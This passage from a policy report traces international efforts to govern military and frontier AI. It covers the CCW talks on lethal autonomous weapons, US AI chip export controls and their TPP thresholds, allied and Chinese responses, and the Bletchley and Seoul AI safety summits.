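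| (g) | Developers and users assess and reduce risks throughout design, testing and deployment | "should" |
| (h) | States consider how the technology could help them comply with IHL | "should" |
| (i) | Policymakers do not attribute human qualities to the technology | "should" |
| (j) | CCW measures do not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology | "should" |
| (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the issue | "offers" |

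A government that endorsed the principles can no longer credibly claim that autonomous weapons fall outside international humanitarian law, or that a machine was responsible for an unlawful attack. However, the text is not a treaty, and states adopted it "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

The principles leave open how much a person has to do. Principle (c), the only one specifically about how people and weapons interact, uses "should" and allows the interaction to take "various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. A government could therefore count choices that its engineers made years before an attack as part of that interaction. Neither "meaningful human control" nor "appropriate levels of human judgment" appears in the list. Principle (d) does mention "command and control", but the phrase refers to the military hierarchy. The principles do not define LAWS,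 ban any particular weapon or settle whether states need a new treaty, so a state that used the radar-hunting munition could accept all of them.

Some of the principles protected the interests of states that opposed new rules. Principle (h) reflects an argument from a 2018 United States paper on the humanitarian benefits of these technologies. Principle (k) gave governments that preferred the CCW a reason to keep the issue there, although its phrase "an appropriate framework" does not exclude other forums.

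The same meeting asked the GGE for recommendations on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework". Supporters of a treaty could read "development" as new law, and opponents could read "clarification" as an explanation of existing law. This wording kept both groups in the talks for two more years, after which the GGE had to make its recommendations.

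### Why the 2021 Review Conference did not agree to negotiate

In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile had already proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, in a paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The GGE's 2020 sessions ended without an agreed substantive report. In 2021 its chair, the Belgian ambassador Pecsteen, organised the talks around a two-track draft, under which states would treat some systems as unacceptable and regulate others to ensure human control. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) reports that the draft also proposed a new group in 2022 with a mandate to "negotiate an instrument".

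According to the campaign, a small group of states including the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia used the consensus rule to remove this content on the last day of the December session. The decision passed to the Sixth Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December. By the fourth day, delegations had a compromise text, produced partly in closed meetings. Acheson (2021) noted in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* that the text contained no negotiating mandate.

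Russia then objected to other parts of the conference document, including the number of days for talks on autonomous weapons in 2022, according to *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, a campaigner's account in InDepthNews. The states parties eventually agreed on ten days. The Japan Times (2021) also named Japan among the countries that had blocked progress towards binding rules. Much of the evidence about individual delegations comes from campaigners who wanted a treaty, but the accounts agree that several military powers opposed one, so winning over the United States alone would not have been enough.

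The opponents had a legal argument as well as a veto. In its 2017 paper, the United States described the law of war as a robust and coherent system for regulating all weapons, which would make a separate treaty unnecessary. Article 36 had replied to a similar British argument in 2013 that existing law neither expressly prohibits autonomous weapons nor expressly requires meaningful human control over each attack. Both descriptions can be correct, because general duties can apply to a weapon even if no rule mentions it.

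The conference told the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", with the CCW's existing protocols as an example. The reference to the protocols left a treaty possible, but "possible measures" could equally mean a list of good practices. Article 36 had argued that slightly rewording an inadequate mandate would leave it inadequate, and had advised supporters of a treaty to unite in calling for negotiations instead.

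### The reports of 2022 and 2023

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) received many proposals under the new mandate. Eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a draft Protocol VI in 2022. Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted principles and good practices. The group's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) lists options ranging from a binding instrument to no further legal measures, without choosing among them. Its conclusions mostly restate existing law, for example that a state is responsible for its internationally wrongful acts. The group recommended that it "intensify" its consideration of proposals and otherwise continue on almost the same terms.

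The 2023 report was more specific. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), it called on states to limit the types of targets a weapon can engage and the duration and scope of its operations, and to train operators adequately. States must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with international law. These limits resemble the controls over place and time that Article 36 had discussed ten years earlier, and governments could accept them without choosing between "control" and "judgment". They would restrict the radar-hunting munition to a smaller area and a shorter flight, but each government would still set the exact limits.

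Later in 2023 the states parties gave the GGE a mandate for 2024 and 2025 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group could now draft provisions in what became its "rolling text", while governments still disagreed about whether those provisions would become a treaty.

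## 2022 to 2026: AI chip controls move outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China without waiting for the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes the control as unilateral and commits the bureau to replacing it if a relevant multilateral regime adopts one for the same technology. The Wassenaar members had not adopted such a control by their December 2025 plenary. By then the US government had revised its rules several times, and its allies had adopted national controls, mostly on goods other than AI chips.

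The bureau justified the rule on the grounds that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and missiles, speed up military planning and monitor its own citizens. Some earlier controls applied only if the seller knew that its product would contribute to a prohibited use. The bureau argued that this test had become less effective because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" removes barriers between civilian research and the defence industry. It made this argument about chipmaking equipment, but the reasoning also applies to chips. Exporters needed a licence for every buyer in China, including hospitals and games companies, and officials reviewed most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning they refused unless there was a strong reason to approve.

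Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. The United States therefore used its "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US export law to certain goods made abroad with US technology or software.

US regulations still contain the Wassenaar entry for computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance above 70 weighted teraflops, and control those computers for "national security". They control AI chips separately, for "regional stability". A single H100 card is below the Wassenaar threshold but still needs a licence under the regional stability controls.

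### How the A800 met the 2022 rule

The 2022 rule controlled a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing speed. To calculate the score, an exporter multiplied the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip could reach 4,800 with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit ones. Connection speed mattered because chips that train a model together have to wait for one another's results if the links are slow.

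Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* gives its speed as 624 trillion 16-bit operations per second with a technique for skipping zeros. The rule excludes gains from that technique, which leaves 312 trillion operations per second, and 312 multiplied by the 16-bit length is 4,992. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

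Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processor but slower links, at 400 gigabytes per second. Its score was still above 4,800, but its data transfer rate was below the rule's limit, so it did not need a licence under the rule. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, lists the A800 and the similar H800 as versions tailored to the rule, but says an exportable chip had to stay below both limits, when staying below either was enough.

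The rule's wording also left some doubt about the score, because it defined the length of an operation by the longest number going in or coming out. AI chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and add the results to a 32-bit total, so a literal reader could have doubled the A100's score to 9,984. Companies told the bureau that the score could be calculated in several ways.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

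The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gave the score a name, Total Processing Performance (TPP), and a clearer formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can do per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is now that of the longest number going into the multiplication, so keeping the running total in 32 bits doesn't affect the score. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores, and if the chip works at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

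The 2023 rule dropped the condition on data transfer between chips, as the National Law Review (2023) notes, and added a second measure:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The area is in square millimetres and includes only logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional type that manufacturers use in their advanced processes. The rule sorts chips into two tiers:

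| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Less powerful (3A090.b) | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less powerful (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The bureau added density to stop buyers from combining many small chips into a system as powerful as one made of restricted chips. Suppose a company had divided the A100 into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still be 6.0 because its area would also be a third of the original. All three chips would therefore need a licence. If the company divided the A100 into four, each chip would have a TPP of 1,248 and fall outside the rule. The buyer would then have to connect four times as many chips, which would require considerably more wiring and power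 and make the system considerably slower.

Applied to four Nvidia chips, the two rules give these results:

| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Links (GB per second) | Controlled in 2022? | Controlled in 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
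| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The A800 lost its exemption because the controls no longer took its slower links into account. Tom's Hardware repeated a Chinese website's report that the A800 ran at 70% of the A100's speed, but that figure may have been for the speed of its links. Even at 70%, the A800's TPP would have been about 3,490 and its density 4.2, so it would still have needed a licence under the rules for less powerful chips.

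Nvidia then designed the H20, which SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, described as one of three new chips exactly at the limits for performance and density. Its TPP is 32 points below the threshold of 2,400. The H20 has the same large die as the H100 but only 15% of its TPP, so the unused silicon lowers its performance density. Because the rules no longer counted link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 gigabytes per second, more than the A100, which the United States had restricted in 2022.

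*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and its successor, the H200, at almost ten times the export threshold. That is correct for the lowest threshold, a total processing performance (TPP) of 1,600. The chips are at 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold, at which a chip needs a licence whatever its performance density.

TPP does not measure how fast a chip can read its memory, which often matters more than arithmetic speed when running a trained model for users. The H20 reads memory faster than the original H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although the chip was below the published limits.

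The rule excludes chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, so the exclusion did not cover it, and Nvidia made a slower version for China. Companies could sell gaming cards above the limit, and data-centre chips in the less powerful tier, after notifying the bureau and waiting up to 25 days for an objection.

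The 2022 licence requirement covered China. In 2023 the bureau extended it to three groups of countries listed in its regulations, leaving out close allies. The groups included countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, through which officials feared chips would reach China. Applications for most of these destinations had a presumption of approval, so the bureau used those licences mainly to find out who was buying. The bureau had also read reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. It therefore required a licence for companies whose headquarters or parent company was in China, wherever they were located.

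### What the allies adopted

Restrictions on chips would achieve less if China could buy the machines to make its own. The United States had restricted exports of American chipmaking equipment in 2022, but other countries also supply this equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Japanese companies supply many other tools. *Export Controls Beyond Security* (Mariani, 2026) reports that the United States secured parallel commitments from Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan in January 2023.

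Japan's controls took effect in July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. Dutch controls followed in September and covered certain deep ultraviolet lithography machines, among other tools. Neither government named China in its rules, and the three countries did not publish a joint text. This let them coordinate without announcing a common policy against China, which would have been harder to defend at home and in Beijing.

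In September 2024 the United States created a more formal way to recognise other countries' controls. A new licence exception lets companies export a listed technology without an individual licence to a country with an equivalent control on it. According to CSIS, eleven countries had implemented or announced such controls: nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia. The scheme covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for all of them. A country could join by changing its own law, without a treaty or a vote, but the US government decided whether the law was equivalent.

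This scheme covered quantum computers, chipmaking equipment, technology for gate-all-around transistors and some machines for 3D printing metal, but not AI chips. Wassenaar members had already negotiated over most of these subjects, so the allies had draft definitions to copy.

The United Kingdom updated its list in March 2024 and Canada in June. CSIS summarises both updates as covering quantum computing and semiconductors. The semiconductor entries cover items such as chips that work near absolute zero, microscopes for inspecting circuits and knowledge of new transistor designs, but not chips like the H100. Neither government set a TPP limit in these updates.

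Several EU member states adopted national lists before the EU acted. France did so in February 2024, Italy in July and Spain in August. Valdis Dombrovskis, then a vice-president of the European Commission, warned that an exporter could move goods freely from a member state that controlled them to one that did not, and export them from there. In 2025 the Commission recommended that governments share information before adding national controls. That November the EU added many of the technologies on the national lists to its common list, in a new "500 series". The separate numbering distinguishes them from items that the established regimes have agreed to control.

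The Commission's overview of the 2025 additions mentions advanced computing chips, so the EU list covers more of this field than the British and Canadian updates. How the EU treats a chip depends on the technical parameters in the list entry, which may differ from the US limits, so a European exporter cannot assume that a chip has the same status under EU and US law.

The allies had little need to copy the TPP rules, because US law still applies to an American chip after it is exported. A British company that wants to resell an H100 to a Chinese customer needs a US licence even if British law requires none. This spares allied governments a difficult decision about China, but they have no say in the threshold. When the US loosens the threshold, as it did in January 2026, their companies and security services have to accept the result.

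### The case for a "Wassenaar minus one"

US and EU officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" at a meeting of their Trade and Technology Council in January 2024. The phrase can mean expelling Russia, founding a new regime without Russia, or keeping the Wassenaar Arrangement and coordinating national controls outside it. Governments have described their actions in less confrontational terms. Japan speaks of measures to "supplement" the arrangement, and the United Kingdom speaks of addressing "weaknesses in the multilateral system".

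Supporters of a formal group want one text that every member applies. Norway's government said its controls depend on as many countries as possible introducing the same ones, because buyers will otherwise get around them. The German engineering association VDMA wanted members to implement the proposals they had already discussed, whatever Russia did. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU noted that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. There is also a security argument, since Russia has reportedly used the arrangement's information exchanges to collect intelligence, according to Mariani.

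Expelling Russia is hardly possible under the consensus rule. CSIS warns that an attempt might also drive out other members. The arrangement includes India and Turkey, whose cooperation would be hard to replace. A new regime would take years to set up, and European governments worry that a group without Russia would become a group against China. Several Swedish industry associations proposed an EU regime instead, which would avoid that problem but leave out the United States and Japan.

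The informal approach has worked fairly well for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. A formal group would make the definitions more uniform, but its members would still have to agree on them. For AI chips, Russia's veto is probably not the main obstacle. The allies could have adopted the US thresholds nationally at any time since 2022, where Russia has no veto, but the British and Canadian updates left them out.

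A larger problem is that many countries are outside any such group. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls, while nearly 150 are in a "grey zone" with weak oversight. Removing one member from Wassenaar would not change that. Japan's trade ministry has suggested working with Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines, none of which belongs to Wassenaar.

### The country tiers and their withdrawal

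On 15 January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have regulated chip sales worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) by the Washington law firm Miller & Chevalier. Tier 1 countries were exempt from licensing. Licence applications for Tier 2 countries had a presumption of approval, and applications for Tier 3 countries, including China, had a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the files of certain advanced AI models.

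Mariani counts about 120 countries that faced caps on their purchases. The United States set the caps in TPP, at about 790 million for a typical Tier 2 country through 2027, or the combined TPP of roughly 50,000 H100s. Officials had first used TPP to decide whether a single chip was too fast, but were now adding it up across chips to limit how much computing power a country could have.

Membership in the Wassenaar Arrangement did not guarantee a place in Tier 1. Poland, Portugal and Switzerland were members but were in Tier 2, while Taiwan, a non-member, was in Tier 1. The tiers also divided the EU, whose single market lets companies move goods between member states.

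On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. Miller & Chevalier reported in mid-2026 that the rule was still formally in place, but that the bureau was not enforcing it and planned to repeal it by the end of September 2026.

### The case-by-case review of January 2026

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with a "case-by-case" review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes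 per second. Exporters still need a licence for these chips.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The limits are just above the specifications of the MI325X. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set limits that included them. Usually, experts decide what level of performance is dangerous before finding out which products exceed it. Including memory bandwidth in the limits does correct a weakness that the H20 exposed.

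To qualify, an exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait for their orders and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. Its shipments of the chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment on US soil. The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The bureau still presumes denial for chips shipped to China from third countries.

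The bureau expected the change of wording to add about 100 licence applications a year, because firms are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

In a statement released with the rule, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Supporters also think a complete ban gives Chinese companies a protected market in which to develop their own chips. Critics reply that the conditions cannot keep the chips away from the military. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) cites Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, who doubts that the bureau can verify where the chips go or how customers use them once they are in China. The laboratory test does not help with that because it confirms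 only how fast the chip is.

The United States collects money from the trade through a 25% import tariff. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains that the tariff applies to products within certain ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth. One range runs from a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, which includes the H200. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States for required testing before they can go to China, so they pass through US customs. The bureau introduced TPP for national security, and it now also helps determine which chips are taxed.

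It is uncertain how many chips China will buy under the new policy. Mariani reports that Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to protect its own industry, while Trump confirmed at a summit with President Xi in May 2026 that approved Chinese companies could still buy it.

### Firms headquartered in China

The government's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about Chinese companies abroad. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) describes how their subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia may have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licences. In May 2026 the bureau issued guidance stating that a company with its headquarters or parent company in China needs a licence wherever it operates. The bureau presented this as a clarification of a requirement in force since 2023. The guidance did not require data centres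 to stop using chips already installed.

The phrase "headquartered in" covers some cases that a destination-based rule misses, but a company can have Chinese owners without having a Chinese parent in the ordinary sense. In September 2025, the bureau tried to address ownership more generally with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies and certain other parties to any firm in which they own at least 50%. China was restricting rare earth exports at the time, and less than two months later, during trade talks, the United States suspended the rule until 10 November 2026. Miller & Chevalier noted in mid-2026 that the rule would then take effect automatically unless the government delayed or revised it.

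Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said the guidance left another gap open because chip factories such as TSMC's no longer had to make extra checks that their advanced chips were not for Chinese shell companies. According to Miller & Chevalier, a separate January 2025 rule on due diligence by factories remained in effect, so the disagreement is about how much checking the remaining rules require.

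### From restricting chips to promoting exports

The Trump administration considered new tiers of its own. A draft rule from early March 2026 sorted buyers by the size of their purchase, according to press reports cited in Fudan University's article. Orders of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light requirements. Larger projects would have needed prior approval. For orders of more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make a "matching investment" in American AI. The government withdrew the draft on 13 March.

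Three days later the Commerce Department invited proposals for the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump had ordered in July 2025. Groups of US companies can offer foreign customers a "full-stack" package of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Some groups keep a complete package ready for any buyer, while others form for a particular deal and supply only the parts it needs. The department selects the groups in consultation with other departments.

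The change from "diffusion" to "exports" reflects a shift in aim from containing the spread of American technology to selling it. The Fudan article argues that the United States still decides who may build advanced data centres, now through the suppliers it selects. This argument has some merit, since companies in the programme still need licences where the chip rules require them. But buyers can still choose another supplier, and such a package has no legal effect on countries that do not want it.

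### What Pax Silica commits its signatories to

The United States hosted several partners in Washington on 12 December 2025 for the first Pax Silica summit, on supply chains for AI and semiconductors. Digital Policy Alert's *United States, Japan, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, Netherlands, United Kingdom, Israel* lists nine governments behind the resulting declaration, the seven in its title plus the United Arab Emirates and Australia. It also records that ten more countries signed at a second summit on 25 June 2026.

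The declaration is a political statement. Its signatories intend to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models, look for joint investments, and protect sensitive technology from countries that might misuse it. The tracker Digital Policy Alert files it under its own category of "export licensing requirement", but the declaration contains no control list or TPP threshold and does not oblige governments to refuse licences. A signatory could sell AI chips to China under its own law without breaking the declaration, although the United States would probably object.

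Pax Silica includes Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, which are not in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and does not include Russia, which is. Its signatories could use their promise to protect sensitive technology as a basis for common controls, but they would first have to agree on which technologies are sensitive and which countries are the concern. The declaration was easier to sign because it left both questions open.

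### China's term: "peaceful uses"

China objected to Western technology controls before the United States restricted AI chips. It sponsored General Assembly resolution 76/234 on international cooperation on "peaceful uses". The Assembly adopted the resolution on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, and the United States and the EU member states voted against it. In the resolution, the Assembly expresses concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes, and urges states not to maintain restrictions incompatible with their obligations. It adopted a second resolution under the same title, 77/96, in December 2022.

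The phrase comes from older arms control treaties. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and most of its parties gave up nuclear weapons in return. By using the same words, China presents access to technology as something developing countries are owed, and export control groups as clubs that withhold it. The argument has some force, because the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement chose one another and their lists also affect countries outside the group. In 2025, the United States also set tiers that determined how much computing power more than a hundred countries could buy, without consulting most of them.

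The comparison with nuclear energy is weaker on verification. International inspectors check that civilian reactors do not supply weapons programmes, but nobody inspects data centres in the same way. The same chip can be used for medical research and then for missile design without leaving any trace visible to outsiders. Some members of the US Congress have proposed that chips should report their location, and US officials already check how some foreign buyers use controlled goods. The Fudan article treats such monitoring as a threat to the host country's sovereignty and data security. But if buyers refuse inspection, sellers cannot easily rely on their promises of peaceful use.

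Under the Chinese term "peaceful uses", a chip's civilian purpose is a reason to allow its sale, whereas under the American "dual-use" rules, the same chip's possible military purpose is a reason to examine or refuse the sale, even if the buyer is civilian. China takes the second approach with its own exports. It adopted a general export control law in 2020 and began requiring licenses to export seven categories of rare earths in April 2025. Its government says it reviews "compliant, civilian-use license applications", but according to Mariani, American buyers complain that it delays them.

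### Evidence on compliance and smuggling

Estimates of how many chips have got around the controls are rough. Tolomia reports that one unnamed source in the chip supply chain told Reuters that hundreds of thousands had gone through the gap concerning Chinese subsidiaries in about a year, though those chips may still be in Malaysia or elsewhere. CNAS has estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Such a wide range makes it hard to judge whether enforcement is improving.

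Company cases provide firmer evidence, though they show only what the authorities discovered. Miller & Chevalier describe three that turned on who the customer was or whose law applied:

| Company | Conduct | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence Design | Sold chip design tools to an alias of a Chinese military university | $140 million in penalties and forfeitures |
| Applied Materials | Shipped equipment after moving assembly and testing to South Korea | About $252 million |
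| Bosch | Supplied German-made sensors and software to Huawei or its affiliates without US licences | About $36 million |

Applied Materials had concluded that work in South Korea made its equipment foreign, based on a customs law test that assigns a product to the country where it was substantially transformed. Under US export law, what matters instead is the American content and technology in the product. Bosch's German factories used equipment and microcontrollers that counted as direct products of American technology or software, so sales from Germany could require a licence from Washington. The bureau said that Bosch's small US export control team lacked the expertise and resources to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020.

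These two cases show how differences between legal systems can lead to violations, even by companies with compliance departments. They do not show that smugglers exploit differences between allied control lists. In the known chip cases, the buyer's identity or location matters more than whether a chip has a TPP of 2,300 or 2,500. Dombrovskis's warning about goods moving within the EU describes a plausible route but gives no evidence of how often exporters have used it.

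Common definitions would therefore help honest companies more than they would hinder smugglers, who lie about the customer whatever the threshold is. The number of inspectors and the quality of checks on buyers probably matter more for stopping smuggling. The bureau received an extra $44 million for enforcement and the protection of sensitive technology in the 2026 budget year. It has asked for another $215 million for 2027, which would more than double its enforcement staff.

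## 2023 to 2024: governments agree to test advanced AI

Chip controls limit who can train a large AI model, but they give officials no information about what a trained model can do. In 2023 governments made the capabilities of trained models a diplomatic issue, under the name "AI safety". Computer scientists had mostly used the phrase for research on keeping AI systems from behaving in ways their designers did not intend. Diplomats broadened it to cover almost any serious harm from an advanced model, including deliberate misuse.

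Some of the official vocabulary came from voluntary commitments that the White House obtained in July 2023 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers to build AI in a "safe, secure, and transparent" manner. In Roll Call's *UN passes US-led resolution on AI technologies* (2024), a US official traces a line from those commitments to a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October, the Bletchley summit in November and a UN resolution the following March. The General Assembly adopted that resolution with a slightly changed version of the companies' wording.

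### "Frontier AI" at Bletchley

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The United States, China and the EU endorsed the summit's declaration, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) places particular risks at the "frontier" of AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition also covers some specialised systems with harmful capabilities, which could include a program for designing biological molecules.

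The word "today's" leaves the threshold unclear. If it refers to November 2023, a cheap model released three years later counts as a frontier model. If it refers to whatever date the reader has in mind, the threshold rises as models improve, and a dangerous model drops out of the definition even though its capabilities have not changed. An export control officer could not apply this definition, but it was good enough for a declaration because no company's legal duties depended on it.

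The declaration does not define "safety". CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) says it defined AI safety as a field of research on the risks of advanced systems, but that is the think tank's interpretation. The text mentions bias, privacy and false content as well as "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models, so governments worried about discrimination and governments worried about biological weapons could both find their concerns in it.

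The declaration gives developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their systems are safe, including through tests and evaluations. It encourages them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Governments take on less responsibility, planning to develop test methods, public-sector expertise and risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate". The declaration does not require companies to submit models for testing or governments to examine them.

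The United States had published its stricter chip rules only two weeks before the summit, so China's endorsement of the declaration was not assured. Several features of the text probably made it easier for governments to endorse. Each government could keep its own approach, "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". The EU was then negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, and the declaration allows for national "classifications and categorisations of risk". The phrase "pro-innovation and proportionate" suited the American and British governments, which preferred voluntary commitments. For China and the developing countries, the declaration refers to inclusion, the digital divide and help with building AI capacity. It does not mention export controls or military uses.

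### A smaller group takes up testing

China was not part of the next day's session on testing, which brought together ten countries, the EU and the leaders of AI companies. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The session produced a chair's statement, a lighter form than a declaration, in which the host summarises what the participants acknowledged.

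The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) goes further than the declaration in assigning responsibilities. Developers devise and run safety tests, and governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders also evaluate frontier models, before and after release. The British government presented this as a move away from leaving safety judgments to companies alone. Governments' role covers models "developed within their countries", which in 2023 put most of the work on the United States. A country that only uses the models depends on other countries to share their results, which they plan to do where they can "safely, securely and appropriately".

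The statement also treats national security as part of safety. It lists national security first among the risks to test for, and refers to future cooperation with governments that have "aligned interests". Testing whether a model can help attack a power grid produces knowledge that an attacker could use, so governments had a reason to keep the group small. The drawback was that they would be discussing test methods without China, which had the most advanced AI industry outside the United States.

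The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at the summit. The British institute's first task was to prepare evaluations for the models due in 2024.

### The Seoul texts

At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, the ten countries and the EU from the Bletchley testing session adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annexed statement of intent on safety science. On the second day, ministers from a wider group, including India, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, endorsed a separate statement. China is not on the list of ministers in the World and Japan Database's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024).

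The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024) commends public bodies that work on the safety of "commercially and publicly available AI systems". Read literally, this phrase excludes systems built only for an army and models that a company uses internally before release. Under the statement, cooperation "may include" sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating tests together. The signatories also state an ambition to develop an international network "among key partners", but do not name them.

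Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included the large American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Zhipu.ai signed even though the Chinese government signed neither of the main statements at the same summit. Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it measures severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says they also promised not to develop or deploy a system whose risks they cannot sufficiently reduce.

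The companies set these thresholds themselves, so two of them could make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both keep their commitments. Governments had no alternative measure to offer. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* notes that the Seoul participants also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and calls designing them an open technical problem.

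Most of the original sixteen companies kept their promise to publish. By March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a research group that tests AI models, included frameworks from at least ten of them. The British institute had more trouble getting access to unreleased models. Computer Weekly cited a report that three of four major developers had not given it such access by April 2024.

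| Text | Date | Who joined | Chinese participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Government |
| Safety testing statement | 2 November 2023 | Ten countries, the EU and AI companies | None |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | All 193 UN members, without a vote | Government |
| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent | 21 May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | None |
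| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at first | One company, Zhipu.ai |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | More than 20 countries | None |
| Network mission statement | 21 November 2024 | Nine countries and the European Commission | None |

### The founding of the Network

In Seoul, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Her department housed the American safety institute and administered the chip controls. The network's members first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

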